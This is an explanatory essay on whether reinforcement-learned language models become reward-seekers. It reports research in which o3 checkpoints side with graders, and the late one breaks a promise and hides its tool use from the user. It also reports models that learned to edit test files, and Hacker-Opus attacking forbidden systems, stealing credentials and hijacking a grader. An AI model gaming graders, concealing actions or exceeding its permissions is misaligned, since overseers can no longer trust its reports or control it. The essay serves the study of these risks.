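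Language models that receive rewards in their prompt, without further training, also differ from AIXI. If somebody reversed all the rewards, AIXI would learn to do the opposite of what it did before. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) found that on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, models did about equally well with true and flipped numerical rewards. The rewards mattered most on a set of programming problems, where they accounted for only half of the improvement. When words such as "failure" and "partial success" replaced the numbers, flipping them did make the models perform worse. The models seem to learn mainly by imitating the attempts they see, which fits Hutter's point that examples carry more information than rewards. However, these experiments didn't test what months of training on rewards do to a network.

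### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to help its user and one that aims for a high score behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes. The full paper on the o3 experiment, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's beliefs about the grader causally influence its behaviour.

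The obvious way to test this is to describe the grader in the prompt, but capable models are suspicious of such descriptions. GPT-5.5 assumed that a conflict between user and grader was a test, and wrote code in the style the user preferred. Another model sided with the user because it thought graders would reward it for doing so.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and textbooks, written as though some claim were true. The claims concerned three harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an ordinary loop. The documents described what somebody rewarded or preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the models couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

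In early trials, a single claim gave ambiguous results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions might use them because it assumes that users like them too.

The final design puts two parties in open conflict. One copy of a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents. If *R* is how often a copy uses comprehensions, the measure is

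$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions}).$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and zero for one that ignores both. Other tests put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, and with a fictional European law, used as a control.

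To check the method, the researchers applied it to three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained each copy to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing copy leaning slightly towards the grader rather than the user. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think they hadn't trained this copy thoroughly enough.

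### What the o3 checkpoints did

OpenAI supplied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that trained o3's capabilities without safety training. The researchers trained 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering every pair of parties, style choice and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps changed comparatively little when users, leadership and the law opposed one another, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to authority in general. The growth in the grader's gap was clear and nearly steady on the short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on longer agentic exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

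Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. Before the test, one version of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
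|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column compares the odds of breaking the promise. In the late checkpoint, the odds were about 6.7 to 1 under one belief and 1 to 10 under the other. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance could change the rate of promise-breaking by only a few percentage points.

When the late checkpoint believed that the leadership demanded honesty, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, but when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its promise. The early checkpoint became more honest after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. In a second test, the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report. The difference between the effects of the two sets was again small for the early checkpoint and large for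 the late one.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail if it didn't edit the file. It made the promise, used the tool and didn't tell the user. The model believed what the documents said about the leadership's wishes but didn't follow them, which is trust without deference, as when the agent opened the lock against the teacher's orders.

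Redwood Research provided two models for a further check. It had trained both on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. On short problems, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that the training had changed Kimi less deeply. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating versions had apparently learned more than that one way to cheat.

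Anthropic has found related evidence inside a more recent model, Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that the model has internal representations of how easily it could hack its training environments, and that these sharpened during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. Turner's objection is weaker for this model, because the grader representation helped it earn reward.

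### How much the o3 result can bear

The rise comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short, simple tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the version of o3 that people used.

Training on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't compare the retrained models with the originals across a wide range of unrelated prompts. If the documents about the grader were more convincing than the others, the gap would be too large at every checkpoint. That alone wouldn't make the gap grow, but better recall of the documents at later checkpoints could. The researchers examined this and several other explanations, and none fitted. A small gap would be harder to interpret, because the model might just have failed to recall the documents during the task.

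The method also compares only the parties that the researchers chose. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, might influence a checkpoint more than the grader does. The method can't show why a model follows the grader, either. A model might value the score for its own sake, or it might want a high score so that training leaves some other aim unchanged. Both kinds of model side with the grader in a test where it is present.

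Schoen, a co-author of the paper, adds that the tested models were almost certainly not trained alongside other agents, but newer models presumably are. A model that is loyal to other agents might not simply pursue its own score.

### When the conflict is in plain sight

The odd-number test is one of several in which the model could see the conflict in its prompt or files. Two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, and their final action aimed to satisfy the grader in 39 to 42 percent. The rates were similar for both checkpoints, so they hardly suggest a rise during training, unlike the experiments with invented documents. Højmark and colleagues consider such tests unreliable because a model may suspect a trap. Still, the checkpoints often followed the grader against the user, though in a minority of cases.

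Anthropic deliberately produced a more extreme case. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat in, and called the result Hacker-Opus. In one simulated hacking exercise, they told it that it had access to the real internet and was not permitted to attack anything outside the exercise. It described another company's systems as real, then attacked them anyway. In other simulations, it stole credentials to reach an answer key and tried to hijack the grader. The checkpoint they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

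Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes Hacker-Opus refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet, as an ordinary Opus would, unless the prompt mentioned that somebody would grade the answer. This fits a model that pursues reward where it sees a way to get some and otherwise keeps its earlier habits. It is hard to explain as a general loss of ethics. AIXI has no earlier habits to return to, because it chooses every action for the reward.

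Models without such deliberate training also cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes refer to an instruction not to cheat in their reasoning, yet ignore it. It cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. But these rationales often presented the exploit as a legitimate solution, so some models may have misunderstood the instructions rather than chosen the grader over them.

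### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The variety of training tasks may help determine whether reinforcement learning strengthens local habits or a general pursuit of reward. Suppose a network can succeed at each kind of task either with a trick that works only on that kind or by working out what the grader checks, which works on every kind. Each trick starts with a thousand times the weight of the general strategy. Training consists of 1,000 tasks, and each task multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.01 if that strategy would have succeeded on it.

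If all 1,000 training tasks are of one kind, the trick and the general strategy grow equally, so the trick stays a thousand times stronger. If the same number of tasks is split between two kinds, each trick grows on 500 tasks and the general strategy on all 1,000, so each trick ends up only seven times stronger than the general strategy. With ten kinds, the general strategy ends up nearly eight times stronger than any of the tricks.

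*Physics of RL* studies this effect in a more careful toy model and hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The less likely a network is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be before such reasoning dominates. The required variety is roughly a straight line when plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, so if a tenfold drop in probability requires three times the variety, a hundredfold drop requires about nine times.

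These results are theoretical. The o3 experiment measured a rise in reward-seeking over one run but didn't compare varied training with uniform training, so it is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it. A proper test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using equal computation, and measure the grader gap in each copy.

The theory also applies to traits other than reward-seeking. A commenter under the *Physics of RL* post pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments too, though it isn't reward-seeking. Honesty, or a wish to do what the user meant, could also be useful in many environments, provided that graders reward it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasises the model's starting point, because a trait that is common before training has more chances to earn reward and so becomes even more common.

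More hopefully, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found that it improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas they hadn't trained it on. The gains persisted when people tried to undo them with hostile prompts. But because the benchmarks also have graders, we'd expect these improvements both from a model that has become more helpful and from one that has become better at guessing what graders reward.

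### This episode or a whole lifetime

AIXI tries to maximise its total reward until the end of its life. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward only in the current episode, which for a coding model is usually its current task. Qi and colleagues found that Hacker-Opus fits this description: it was willing to tamper with its reward during a task, but they found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the episode, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research.

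This difference affects how patient an agent is. In the earlier example, AIXI put off seizing the reward channel for 100 cycles to raise its chance of success from 95 to 99 percent. An agent that cared only about an episode of 50 cycles would try at once, because it would expect a reward of 47.5 from trying and 45 from obeying. People are therefore more likely to catch such an agent while it is still weak. Most of the cheating researchers have seen so far is of this impatient kind, and it is weak evidence about whether any system is waiting.

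The contrastive test can't settle this either. An AIXI that was waiting for a chance to control its reward channel would side strongly with the grader, because the grader still determined its reward. Once it controlled the channel, its beliefs about the grader would stop affecting its behaviour and the gap would fall to zero. A falling gap could therefore mean either that a model had become loyal to its users or that it no longer needed its grader to get reward.

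Researchers disagree about whether training on short episodes could produce long-term aims. In the discussion under *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant argues that training should reinforce secret attempts to gain power only if they bring reward within the period it counts, which is currently short. The participant accepts that long-term desires might still arise by accident, but thinks this justifies saying "this might happen" rather than predicting doom. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes one way long-term aims might arise after training. A single copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps because somebody gave it an ambitious task, and pass the goal to other copies through shared memory, so the goal would need to arise only once.
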